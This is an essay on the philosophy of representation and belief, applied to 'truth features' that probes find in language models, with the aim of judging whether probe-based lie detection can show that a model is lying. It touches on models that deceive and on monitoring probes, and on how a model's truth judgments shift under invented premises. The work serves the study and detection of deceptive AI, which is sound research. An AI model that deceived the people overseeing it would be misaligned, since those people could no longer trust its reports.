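On Millikan's theory, a representation needs a reader, but its producer also limits what it can mean. She rejects the interpretation, held by many commentators, that the reader alone fixes content. They read her this way because the reader's needs play such a large role in her theory. One objection to the theory is that only uninfected food ever helped a frog, so the frog's signal should mean "uninfected food". She replies that the frog's visual system would then need the function of producing signals that map onto uninfected food, and it cannot have that function because nothing that reaches the frog's eyes distinguishes infected food from uninfected.

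### Papineau's version

David Papineau developed a similar theory that starts with desires. A desire's content is the effect it has the function of producing. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition under which actions based on it are guaranteed to satisfy the desires behind them. If I want food and a belief leads me to the fridge, the trip will satisfy my desire provided there is food in the fridge, so the belief's content is that there is food in the fridge. Because real actions depend on many beliefs at once, Papineau applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs and works out each belief's content by comparing the sets it belongs to.

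In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) gives a more general version that also covers animals without beliefs and desires. Suppose a reader responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the reader's function is to achieve an end E. Then R represents C, the condition that ensures B achieves E. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear a certain alarm call, which protects them if there is an eagle overhead. So the call means "eagle", even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls. Papineau is more willing than Millikan to let the reader's behaviour determine content, and on his account the cause of the call makes no difference to what it means.

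He also reads the frog's signal a little differently. The end E has to be the reader's own job, meaning its most immediate effect and not everything that should follow from it. The prey-catching system's job is to catch insects, while other organs digest them. If the frog catches a fly and its stomach fails, the prey-catching system has still done its job. The signal therefore means "flying insect" and not "nutrients".

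Papineau treats interpretation as a way of acting, so a reader need not understand what it reads. A monkey interprets a call as meaning "eagle" if the call leads it to act in a way that suits the presence of an eagle. This avoids a regress, since understanding presumably involves further representations, which would need readers of their own. On this account, the reader of a feature in a language model could be a fairly simple mechanism in a later layer.

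### Shea's two proposals

In 2007 Shea argued that theories of this kind pay too little attention to input. People often explain success by truth, as when they say that the bees found nectar because the dance was accurate. But if "accurate" only means that the conditions for success were in place, this explanation is nearly circular. Shea therefore proposed that a representation must also have carried correlational information about the condition it represents, at the time when selection was shaping its use.

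His 2018 book relies less on evolution. It starts from what Shea calls task functions, outcomes that a system produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. "Robustly" means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers in response to both temperature and light barely qualifies, and one that responds only to temperature does not. Natural selection, learning from feedback, and the outcome's contribution to the system's own survival can each stabilise an outcome. Deliberate design can also give a system a task function. The system's internal states get their content from exploitable relations to the world, such as correlations, that explain how the system performs its task functions.

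The later account still needs a reader in the loose sense of some part of the system whose behaviour depends on the state. A correlation cannot help to explain how a system performs a task if nothing in the system responds to the state that carries it. But the account does not need a reader in Millikan's sense, an identifiable subsystem whose output fixes the content. Shea counts this as an advantage, because brain circuits are full of feedback loops and connections that bypass the usual stages. Citing the philosopher Rosa Cao, he says it is very hard to find a principled way of picking out consumers in the brain. Landau and Keren credit Shea with an emphasis on downstream consumers, but that describes Millikan better.

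A reader in this loose sense isn't enough for Shea, either. The movement of a rifle's firing pin correlates with the pull of the trigger, and the cartridge responds by firing. Calling the cartridge a reader and saying that the pin represents the trigger pull would add nothing to the causal explanation, and Shea wants talk of content to improve the explanation. By that standard, a language model feature that only triggered one fixed phrase might not be a representation either.

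Landau and Keren follow Shea in thinking that learning and design can supply functions, as evolution does. This matters for language models because they did not evolve. Training seems a plausible source of functions, since it repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its output. But not everything training leaves behind need have a function. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) notes that, on theories in Millikan's tradition, a state needs the right history of selection and the right kind of downstream use to qualify, and merely varying with the environment is not enough.

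### Conditions for language models

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, does without history and offers four conditions. An internal state R of a system represents something, z, if:

1. R carries information about z.
2. The system can exploit that information, which means that its behaviour towards z can depend on R in a way that fits R's content.
3. Exploiting the information enables the system to behave robustly in ways related to z.
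4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman illustrates the conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk is not exploiting its information about streets. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but a driver who follows it does nothing related to ink. So for that driver, the map represents the streets but not the printer's stock of ink.

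Unlike Shea, Yetman does not tie representation to success. A driver who consistently holds the map the wrong way round will get lost in a consistent way, but it would be strange to conclude that she has no map. This matters for lie detection because a model that reliably asserted the opposite of what its truth feature indicated would give wrong answers but still be using the feature.

The second condition resembles a demand Cao makes in *Putting representations to use* (2022). In a passage Yetman quotes, Cao writes that changing a representation should change behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". Suppose researchers push a model's activation along its truth direction and the model starts producing gibberish. Its behaviour depends on the feature, but in a way unrelated to truth. The evidence would be much better if the model switched from denying a statement to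 affirming it and also began to draw conclusions from it.

### What follows for an unread feature

Take again the extreme case of a truth feature that a probe can read perfectly but that the next matrix maps to zero.

On Millikan's theory, the feature represents nothing because it has no reader whose success ever depended on the feature matching the truth. Papineau's theory cannot assign the feature a condition C because there is no behaviour B. On Shea's, the feature's correlation with truth would have to help explain how the model performs its tasks, and it does not. These philosophers disagree about other cases, including frogs, but their theories all imply that this feature represents nothing. If they are right, the inference from a probe result to a lie fails at its second step, before the question of belief arises.

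Yetman's account does not rule out unread features as representations. An unread feature meets the first of Yetman's four conditions and fails the other three. But Yetman presents the four as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails some of them might still be a representation. Ruling out unread features would take a further argument that representation requires use.

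Baker and colleagues find that researchers in different fields apply different standards for what counts as a representation. Some accept any state that carries information, some require the information to be useful or in a usable format, and others require the system to use it. Whether a usable but unused state qualifies, they write, may "depend on who you ask". The vanishing direction passes the usual test of a usable format, since a linear probe can decode it. But Baker and colleagues also describe usability as availability, which means that parts of a system can't use a state that has no way of influencing them. By that standard, only the researcher can use the direction, so it could fail even the intermediate requirement.

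A feature that once had a reader may be an exception. Suppose researchers delete the working reader of a model's truth feature. The feature may still have its function, just as an alarm call may in a colony that has gone deaf. But if the reader had disappeared early in a long training run, the feature would have lost whatever content it once had, according to theories that tie functions to recent selection. It would be more like an emu's wings, which no longer have the function of flight even though ancestral forelimbs did.

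These theories also imply that a truth feature with readers may represent something other than truth. A language model first learns to predict text. Suppose its later layers use a truth feature only to predict whether the writer will treat a statement as true. In Papineau's scheme, the feature's content is the condition under which that response achieves its end. That condition might be "the text will treat this as true" rather than "this is true". A probe trained on ordinary factual statements could not distinguish the two. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text, and the answer may well depend on what the readers do.

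### An alarm call that nobody hears

A beaver might spot a predator and slap the water when no other beaver is near enough to hear it and dive. It would be odd to conclude that the splash meant nothing, or that its meaning depended on who was within earshot.

Consumer theories avoid this conclusion because proper functions belong to types. A type is a general kind, such as the beaver's warning splash, and a token is a single instance of it. A token splash has the function of warning other beavers because earlier splashes of the same type did so, and it has that function even if it fails to warn any. Most tokens of a type may never perform their function. Papineau's example is sperm, whose function is to fertilise an egg, although nearly all die without doing so.

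The same reasoning can apply to dormant features. If a truth feature is idle while a model translates a sentence but determines the model's answer to a question about that sentence, the feature belongs to a type that has a reader. It can then represent the sentence as true during the translation as well. The reasoning doesn't apply to a direction that the next matrix always maps to zero, or to tree rings, since no part of any tree has ever responded to them as a record of age.

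Yetman reaches a similar result without relying on functions. Harding had earlier proposed checking whether a system uses information to perform a specified task, so a feature that is dormant during translation would not count as a representation for that task. Yetman objects that having a map of Toronto should help to explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, not just how they make one particular trip. On this view, what a feature does when the model answers questions can count towards whether it is a representation in general.

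All of this assumes that the feature in the translation and the feature in the question are of the same type. For alarm calls, the type is fairly easy to identify because hearers respond to a particular sound. The closest equivalent in a language model is probably the same direction in the same layer, because that is what later parts of the model can respond to. But Poulis and colleagues found that asking whether a statement is correct can change the truth direction. If the parts of the model that answer questions respond only to the new direction, the old one may have no reader on any input, rather than being merely dormant. To show that a truth feature found in plain statements is dormant, researchers would have to show that the same direction affects what the model does on other inputs.

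## What do rival theories of representation say about unread features?

Consumer theories imply that an unread truth feature represents nothing, but many philosophers reject these theories. If something other than a reader gives a state its content, an unread feature might have content.

### What a state is supposed to indicate

Fred Dretske started from the information a state carries rather than from what the state goes on to do. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his theory, a state R indicates a condition C if C obtains and the probability of C given R is exactly one, assuming certain background conditions hold. A truth feature that is right 95% of the time would meet this standard only if every error came from a failure of the background conditions. Indication alone can't account for misrepresentation, because a state can't indicate a condition that doesn't obtain.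 Dretske therefore held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" still has the function of indicating the fuel level, so it misrepresents that level when the tank is empty.

Karen Neander's later theory, which covers only perception, replaces indication with causal response. If a perceptual system has the function of producing R in response to C, then R represents C. This can give a very different result from Millikan's theory, as an imaginary species called the kimu shows. Red things cause a state that the kimu enjoy, so they climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The climb happens to take them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The kimu's response has helped them only because there were no snorf on the hill, so on Millikan's theory the state means "no snorf here", whereas on Neander's it means "red".

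On both theories, an unread feature needs a function to represent anything, even if it has the right causes. A state gets a function from something it did that led selection or learning to preserve it. Selection favoured frogs whose eyes responded to small, dark, moving things because those frogs ate better, and they ate better only because their tongues responded to the signal. If nothing had ever responded to it, selection could not have favoured the signal for what it indicated. In Neander's theory, a state needs a reader to have a function, although the reader does not determine what the state represents.

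The training of a language model works in a similar way. Take a direction v that the next matrix W maps to zero, and write the activation as a = u + cv, where c is the amount of v and u is the rest. The matrix's output is o = Wa. If ℓ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, then

∂ℓ/∂c = ∇ℓ(o)·Wv = 0

Training changes each earlier weight according to its effect on the loss. As long as Wv = 0, none of that effect runs through c, so training never adjusts a weight because of how the weight affects c. If c tracks the truth anyway, it does so as a by-product, like the thumping of a heart. But training also adjusts W, and if a slight dependence on c would reduce the loss, training will tend to push Wv away from zero. The feature then has a reader and may acquire a function.

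The same reasoning applies when a model encodes the same information twice. Suppose an early layer encodes whether a statement is true along two directions, and later layers read only one of them. Training favoured the layer for putting the information where later layers could use it, so the unread copy is a by-product with no function of its own.

The case is different if researchers deliberately train a model to keep its truth feature readable by a monitoring probe. The feature then exists because it indicates truth, which is useful to the researchers. It would plausibly have the function of indicating truth even if nothing in the model read it, just as a fuel gauge has its function although no part of the engine uses its reading. But the gauge's reading is not a belief held by the car, and the feature would likewise represent the truth to the researchers rather than to the model.

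### Maps that nothing consults

A map resembles a city whether or not anyone looks at it. Some theories ground representation in this kind of likeness, and Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, works out what they imply for models trained on text. A structural correspondence pairs internal states with external things so that relations among the states mirror relations among the things. If m is the pairing, then for any two states a and b,

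R(a, b) holds exactly when S(m(a), m(b)) holds.

R and S can be quite different. In a rat's hippocampus, each place cell fires when the animal is in a particular spot, and the cells for neighbouring spots tend to have strong excitatory connections. Here R is a strong connection between cells and S is nearness in space.

An unread feature could easily take part in such a correspondence. If the directions that W does not read arranged the world's cities by latitude and longitude, the model would contain an accurate map that none of its parts used. If likeness were enough for representation, that map would represent the world.

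But likeness is not enough, because correspondences are too easy to find. If we pair a hundred internal states with a hundred stars at random, and let R hold between two states whenever their stars are within ten light years of each other, the pairing preserves the relation perfectly. Requiring a more natural relation, such as distance between activations, only partly solves the problem. Williams imagines that distances in a frog's neural activity match, by chance, the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog does not represent the asteroids.

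Most structural theorists therefore add that the system must exploit the correspondence. Following Shea, Williams divides this into two requirements. Later processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relation, and the system's success at its tasks must depend on how well the internal structure matches the external one. Brain cells may differ slightly in colour in a pattern that happens to match something outside the brain, but no process in the brain responds to those colours, so the pattern fails the first requirement. The unread map of cities fails it too. A structural theory could count the map as a representation only by dropping the exploitation requirement, and it would then have to count the stars and asteroids as well.

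Williams finds some evidence that language models are sensitive to such relations. In an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, models produced "Warsaw" as Poland's capital by adding a certain vector in certain layers. Without that addition, they produced "Poland". When the researchers added the same vector in runs about other countries, it tended to promote the right capital, such as Beijing for China, though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

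Success is harder to assess, because a correspondence with the world may be a side effect of a correspondence with the statistics of text. Chen and colleagues pushed activations away from the location that a probe implied for a city, and the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams points out that Chen's team did not run the same test on a rival structure, such as how often place names occur together. Researchers would have to alter each correspondence separately to see which matters more to the model's success.

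What counts as success also depends on training. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. For a model trained only to predict text, "Warsaw" would still be a successful answer, because people would still write it. Williams argues that the same answer could count as a failure for a model also trained on human ratings of honesty and helpfulness. On this account, further training might change what a truth feature represents even if the feature stayed the same.

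### Content as a researcher's tool

The theories discussed so far assume that what a state represents doesn't depend on who is studying it. Frances Egan disagrees, and Heemskerk (2025) reconstructs her argument in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* in order to answer it. In Egan's view, a scientific explanation of a mental capacity consists of the mathematical function that a mechanism computes, the algorithms and structures that compute it, and facts about what the internal states normally occur with. Content is a "gloss" that scientists add to connect this explanation with what their readers care about. For example, activity in part of the brain may occur with faces, face-like shapes and two dots above a curved line, but scientists say that it represents faces because they want to explain face recognition.

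By the same reasoning, "true" is a convenient gloss for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, at least for researchers who hope to catch lies. Others could call it "commonly accepted" if that suited their project better. But Egan requires content to bear on the capacity that scientists are explaining. An unread feature contributes to none of the model's capacities, so a gloss on it would not help explain any of them.

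Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, asks what scientists gain by talking about representations, rather than what a representation is. He answers that it lets them use the structure of the environment as a model of a system's causal structure. For example, researchers studying the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose gears calculated the positions of heavenly bodies, treat a pin in a slot as representing an irregularity in the Moon's motion. This helps them work out how the gears operate. Richmond regards his view as a form of realism, because the causal structures are real and claims about them can be true. He doesn't require a history of selection or design.

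On Richmond's approach, whether an unread feature counts as a representation seems to depend on the researcher's project. A researcher modelling how a language model answers questions should leave the feature out, since it plays no part in producing the answers. Another who wants to explain how the early layers come to separate true statements from false ones might find it helpful to describe the feature as representing truth. But whether a model has lied surely can't depend on which layers someone chooses to study, so this kind of representation is too weak to support an accusation of lying.

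In his reply to Egan, Heemskerk accepts her requirements that content must help distinguish states and that a change in content must make a difference to the system. His example is Chang and Tsao's study of face recognition in macaques, which described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for aspects of its appearance such as skin texture. Each cell in effect multiplied these numbers by its own set of weights and added up the results, as a linear probe does with an activation. Some cells gave most weight to shape and others to appearance. Heemskerk argues that both types compute the same function, so only their content distinguishes them. Egan might answer that the different weights are part of the mathematics, but Heemskerk thinks the weights would be arbitrary numbers without the features of faces they correspond to.

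Heemskerk limits content to what later stages of processing can decode, to make sure that content matters to the system. He imagines a neuron that fires 50 times a second for green and 100 times for blue, connected to cells that treat every rate above 50 as 50. An experimenter could use the neuron's activity to tell the colours apart, but the rest of the brain could not. Heemskerk writes that information a system cannot extract "may as well not exist for the system itself".

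So this defence of content doesn't support attributing content to an unread feature, because it makes content depend on what the system can read. It would also limit the content of features that a model reads only in part. For example, if later layers responded only to whether a truth score was positive, a probe that distinguished a weak "true" from a strong one would detect more than the feature represented.

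However, Heemskerk's own example does not fully meet his standard. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers could reconstruct a face from about 200 cells, but only hypothesised that the brain decodes the cells the same way. Heemskerk acknowledges that this hypothesis needs further testing. A truth probe leaves researchers in much the same position.

### Information, usability and use

Some of this disagreement may be about which concept of representation a given study needs. Baker and colleagues arrange the standards researchers apply into three levels: carrying information, being usable and being used.

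Level 1 is very permissive. By its standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited she is, and every layer of a neural network represents the network's input.

Level 2 requires useful information, a usable format or both, and a signal can have one without the other. The signals leaving the retina carry useful information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them much further before it can use that information. Conversely, a rat's brain activity can record the texture of a maze's walls in an easily decodable form even though the texture doesn't help the rat find its way out.

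Level 3 requires that the system actually use the information. When a monkey judges which way a field of dots is moving, many of its cells may carry information about direction. At this level, only the cells that contribute to the judgement count as representing direction. Researchers identify them by intervening on the cells and checking whether the judgement changes.

An unread truth feature passes Level 1 but fails Level 3. It passes Level 2 by the usual test, linear decoding, though perhaps not if "usable" means available to other parts of the system.

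Baker and colleagues think the levels serve different research aims, and don't regard Level 3 as the correct standard that the others approximate. Someone building a device that lets a paralysed person move a robotic arm needs brain signals that the device can decode, and it may not matter whether those signals move any muscles. Similarly, a lie detector could be useful because a monitor can act on a truth feature that the model doesn't use. But the claim that the model is lying is about the model, not the monitor, and seems to require at least Level 3.

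Level 3 has a drawback that gives some reason to count unread features as representations. Baker and colleagues describe someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound alone. The phrase hardly affects how she responds to speakers of the language until she begins to learn the language, but an account of her learning would have to mention the phrase. A truth feature could likewise do nothing now and become important after further training, since a small change to W would cause the model to read it. Anyone trying to predict the effects of that training has good reason to keep track of the feature, and might reasonably call it a representation. But this shows only that the model could come to use the feature, which is little evidence that it currently takes the statement to be true. Baker and colleagues also think that a system could plausibly have representations at all three levels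 without having beliefs.

### Do consumer theories find too many representations?

Those who complain that Level 3 overlooks states not yet in use think its standard is too strict, but critics of Millikan's theory more often complain that it is too lenient. Like the rifle's firing pin, the spark that ignites the powder in a flintlock pistol has a producer and a consumer, but it would be very odd to say that the spark represents the trigger's movement. Hormones raise the same problem. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, causes the release of vasopressin, which makes the kidneys retain more water. Millikan's theory seems to imply that vasopressin represents concentrated blood, but the causal story already explains what the kidneys do and why, so calling vasopressin a representation adds little.

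Some philosophers accept that simple systems like these contain representations and argue that describing them this way is useful. Others add a condition. Schulte suggests that the producer of a sensory representation must be able to detect the same thing from varying stimulation, as people see a plate as round from many angles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Butlin instead proposes an "active consumer", in which one process generates the behaviour and another coordinates it with conditions in the environment.

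Ants are active consumers of alarm signals. When they smell one, they rush towards its source, using machinery for turning and walking that also works in many other situations. A separate mechanism detects the signal and sets that machinery going. To test for this separation, one can look for the smallest mechanism whose job includes responding to the signal and the smallest whose job is to generate the behaviour. The consumer is active if neither is part of the other. The kidneys are passive because the receptors that respond to vasopressin are part of the mechanism that retains water.

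A language model could have readers of both kinds. Suppose the final matrix converts a truth feature in the last layer directly into a higher probability for "Yes". The matrix both responds to the feature and generates the output, so it resembles the kidneys. Now suppose a middle layer reads the feature, and this affects whether the model agrees, objects or offers a correction, which it can also do for other reasons. That reader looks much more like an ant. In practice it may be hard to tell where one mechanism ends and another begins, as it is in brains.

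If the complaint about leniency is sound, the standard becomes stricter. Unread features still fail, and so do some features that are read. Schulte adds his constancy condition to theories that already require functions. A truth feature could meet that condition without being read, by responding in the same way to a statement, its paraphrases and its translations. But it would count as a representation only if this kind of constancy were sufficient by itself.

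### Swampman

Another objection is that consumer theories make content depend on the past. Suppose particles collide by chance and form an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. This Swampman talks as Davidson would, but he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. If functions come from past selection or learning, his brain states have no functions, and according to Millikan, Dretske and Neander they have no content either. Many people find it incredible that he has no beliefs.

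The equivalent for language models would be a model whose weights came from a random number generator and happened to match a trained model's exactly. The two models would give the same answers, and every probe and intervention would have the same results on both. (An ordinary copy of the trained model is different because it inherits the training history.) If only the trained model has representations, researchers could not establish that a model has any by examining its weights and activations unless they also knew where the weights came from.

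Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition about Swampman is mistaken. They think beliefs may be impossible without the right history, just as water is impossible without H₂O, even though in 1700 it was natural to think otherwise. Papineau is willing to grant that Swampman might have beliefs, because he takes his theory to be about what beliefs are in the actual world, which contains no Swampmen.

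Other philosophers avoid the problem by changing the account of functions. For Nanay, a trait's function is to do whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. For Piccinini, functions are regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival, and a sensory representation must also be able to guide behaviour. Either account could give content to Swampman's states, and something similar might work for the randomly generated model. But neither seems to give content to an unread feature, because a direction that the next matrix erases contributes nothing and can't guide anything. Nanay's account might include the feature if "would" covered altered versions of the model in which something reads it, but that would be a generous interpretation.

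Under historical theories, the only kind of unread feature that might keep its content is a truth feature whose working reader researchers have deleted. A theory based only on what the feature can do now, not on its history, would imply that even this feature lost its content when it lost its reader.

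## What does belief require beyond representation?

A child who hears the story of Little Red Riding Hood represents a wolf as lying in the grandmother's bed, but she doesn't believe a wolf is there. She can also represent her brother's belief that there is a wolf under his bed while being sure he is wrong. In the same way, a language model might represent a statement as true, on whichever theory of representation is correct, without believing it.

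Philosophers describe belief as a propositional attitude, a relation between a thinker and a proposition (roughly, what a sentence says). People can also suppose, hope, fear or want something that others believe. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of supposing that it is raining to work out that, if so, the match will be off. He adds that the attitude matters for safety, since a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal.

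### Where a model keeps belief and reality apart

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red.", followed by either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is" for the model to complete. When completing the sentence about what Anna thinks, the models they analysed gave the believed colour in at least 82% of cases and the real colour in at most 3%.

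To find where a model stores the colour, they searched for a small set of directions in its activations that controls the answer. When they copied the activation's position along these directions from a run about a red cup into a run about a blue one, the answer changed from "blue" to "red". They call these directions the value slot. A slot found using only questions about Anna's belief kept 87% to 95% of its effect on questions about reality, depending on the model. The slot seems to hold "blue" without any mark of whether blue is the real colour or only what Anna thinks.

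The model separates belief from reality at the end of the question, in another set of directions that Steele and colleagues call a router. They took the router's component from a text about a different object in a different colour and inserted it into a question about the cup. The answer switched between the cup's believed colour and its real one every time, and never to the other object's colour. When they removed the router, OLMo-2-7B's correct answers fell from 96% to zero on questions about belief and from 100% to 2% on questions about reality.

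In the study, a linear probe at the colour word itself could distinguish perfectly between words from the clause about belief and words from the clause about reality. But the slot that controls the answer carries no tag marking which clause the colour came from, so the probe's result alone could mislead someone into thinking that the stored colour is tagged. Some later part of the model may still use the information the probe found, since the model has to pick out the right colour somehow.

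The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the sentences came from a few templates. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether any of these states are beliefs. Even the "reality" answers show only what the model treats as real according to the text, and the model need not believe that there is a cup. But if other features work like the value slot, finding a feature for "the cup is blue" does not show whether the model accepts that content, attributes it to someone or merely entertains it.

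### Four conditions for a belief-like feature

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, try to say what a feature would need to count as a belief. They start from the difficulty of measuring a model's beliefs by the methods that work for people. Suppose someone has a degree of belief p in a statement and announces the number x. Under a payment rule known as the Brier score, she gets 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the statement is true and 1 − x² if it is false. She therefore expects to receive

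p(1 − (1 − x)²) + (1 − p)(1 − x²)

The derivative with respect to x is 2(p − x), so she does best by announcing exactly p. This method only works on someone who wants money, and a language model can't receive any and may not care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein instead propose looking inside the model for a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false and helps determine the output. They set four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

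Accuracy requires the feature to be mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. We attribute beliefs partly to explain success, and true beliefs would help explain why a model answers so many questions well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter can reasonably start by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. Accuracy is not enough, because on the settled questions that researchers can test, truth coincides with other properties the feature might represent instead, such as being commonly believed. A probe can also score well on those questions and still fail on negations.

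Coherence requires the probabilities a probe reads from the feature to be consistent across related sentences. If the probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 0.1, and "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" no more than 0.9. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning shouldn't change its probability. If a probe scored "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than seven" very differently, it would be hard to say what the model believed about the two numbers. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to one. However, a set of falsehoods can also be coherent, so a feature that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would pass the same test.

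Uniformity means that the same probe works across subjects, so that one that decodes beliefs about the locations of cities also works for the sizes of numbers. If truth lay in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, the feature would fail this condition. The condition matters because researchers want to read a model's beliefs on questions they can't answer themselves, and they need some assurance that the probe still works there. But plenty of features unrelated to belief are also uniform. For example, a feature that recorded whether a sentence contains the word "not" might work the same way for every subject.

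Finally, use requires the model to rely on the feature as it would rely on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple on a walk in the rain. If researchers pushed the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model started to recommend the newspaper, that would be evidence of use. Yet models also use features that are not beliefs, such as the one for grammatical number that makes "are" more likely than "is" after "people". Use is also difficult to test, because how a belief affects behaviour depends on the believer's goals. A model whose goal was to inform people and one whose goal was to deceive them would both benefit from accurate beliefs, but they would give opposite answers.

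A feature that the rest of the model doesn't use could be accurate about every statement, consistent under every rewording and the same for every subject. It would still fail the test of use, because it couldn't affect the model's outputs, such as its recommendations for a walk in the rain.

All four conditions are matters of degree. Even people's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent, and Herrmann and Levinstein say only that the better a feature meets the conditions, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. But excellent accuracy probably could not make up for the model not using the feature at all, because they also say that a representation with no belief-like role in the model would not be useful in the way they want.

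Usefulness is a weaker justification for requiring uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, and accept that what counts as uniform depends on the available techniques. With better tools, researchers might find a pattern in truth features that had seemed unrelated. It would be strange if the model acquired beliefs as a result, since nothing in it would have changed. Uniformity makes more sense as a condition for measuring belief well than as a condition for having beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein come close to this view when they allow that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

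### Does accuracy rule out false beliefs?

A lie detector has to distinguish a dishonest model from a mistaken one, so it can't use a definition of belief that excludes mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that their accuracy requirement applies only to a suitable sample of questions. Once researchers have found a feature that is accurate on questions the model should get right, they can read the same feature on other questions to discover what the model gets wrong.

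Herrmann and Levinstein also consider requiring a model's beliefs to be reasonable instead of true. Researchers could fill a model's training data with falsehoods, and its errors would then be reasonable given its evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this alternative for ordinary models because reasonableness is harder to test and does less to explain a model's success, but they allow that it might suit a model trained on artificial data.

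This seems a good answer for a model that is right about most things. But a feature that tracked what experts accept would also do well on the sample, and a researcher might then mistake the experts' errors for the model's own false beliefs. To rule this out, researchers would need evidence that the model uses the feature, and questions on which the model's behaviour diverges from expert opinion.

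### How stable are a model's truth judgments?

We also expect beliefs to last. Someone who believes on Monday that Surat is in India should still believe it on Tuesday unless she learns something relevant. Herrmann and Levinstein leave stability over time out of their conditions, partly because philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires it. But they suggest that it may be reasonable to ask for some stability within a single conversation.

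In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues tested 16 models with statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used invented names that the models were unlikely to have seen, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." The researchers trained probes to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained them with the invented statements labelled as true and counted how many genuinely true statements the probes no longer classed as true. The figure was 2.1% for statements about cities and 32.7% for definitions of words. Labelling the fictional statements as true instead had a much smaller effect, 4.1% for definitions.

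Retraining a probe moves the boundary that the researchers draw through a model's activations, but it does not change the model or the activations. The result shows that invented definitions lie close to true ones in the activations, which is a reason to distrust the boundary. It is not evidence that the models lost a third of their beliefs about words.

A second experiment did test the models' behaviour. Dies and colleagues put 100 of the invented statements into the prompt and asked whether a true statement was true, false or neither. Across the models, 36.3% of the true statements about cities went from "true" to "false" or "neither". The models had accepted only about 61% of these statements to begin with, so they abandoned about three in five of those. Fictional statements caused a loss of 26.1%. The experiment did not include a prompt with 100 ordinary facts, so some of the loss may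 come from the length of the preamble rather than its content. Even so, if a list of made-up cities can change a model's judgment about where Surat is, that judgment is a poor candidate for a settled belief.

### States that inform only one process

A feature can have a stable effect on a model's output and still be too isolated to count as a belief. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) described mental states that help produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves, which he called subdoxastic ("below belief"). The usual example is grammar. When you understand a sentence, your mind may apply rules that you have never heard of and couldn't state.

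According to Stich, beliefs differ from such states in two ways: we have conscious access to our beliefs, and our beliefs are inferentially integrated, meaning they combine freely to yield new conclusions. For example, a linguist's mind might use a grammatical rule R while she believes that if R holds, a rival's theory is wrong. Yet she does not conclude that the theory is wrong, and she may even argue in print that R does not hold. The process by which she understands sentences depends on R, but she does not believe R.

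If Stich is right, showing that some part of a model reads a truth feature does not show that the model believes what the feature represents. Suppose the feature only makes "Actually" a more likely next word after a false sentence, and does not affect the model's advice, its conclusions or its answer when someone asks whether the sentence is true. That feature would resemble the linguist's rule more than a belief.

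Researchers can look for integration by changing what a model has stored and checking whether related outputs change accordingly. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues altered a middle layer of the language model GPT-J so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Its travel advice for seeing the tower was also to fly to Rome, so the change had spread to at least one related judgment. But when a prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the output did not mention the Eiffel Tower. The stored fact was integrated in only one direction, whereas we would expect much more consistent integration in a person who had come to believe it.

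Access to consciousness is harder to apply because nobody has established whether language models are conscious. If Stich's requirement applies literally, a model that isn't conscious has no beliefs. The nearest thing researchers can test is whether a model can report a state, but a model could report a state without integrating it with its other states. A discussion of Stich on the Brains blog, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a person who has conscious access to a principle of syntax, and would judge it true, but never draws conclusions from it. The equivalent would be a model that answers a direct question correctly but doesn't use the answer in anything else it does. For lie detection, integration looks like the more useful test, since a liar by definition does not report what she believes.

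### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

If belief depends on such a wide range of effects, perhaps it is simply the pattern they form. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends a version of this view, called dispositionalism, on which you can believe something without anything in your head representing it. To believe that there is milk in the fridge is, roughly, to have enough of the dispositions that go with that belief, such as going to the fridge when you want milk, saying "yes" when someone asks if there is any, and feeling surprised to find none.

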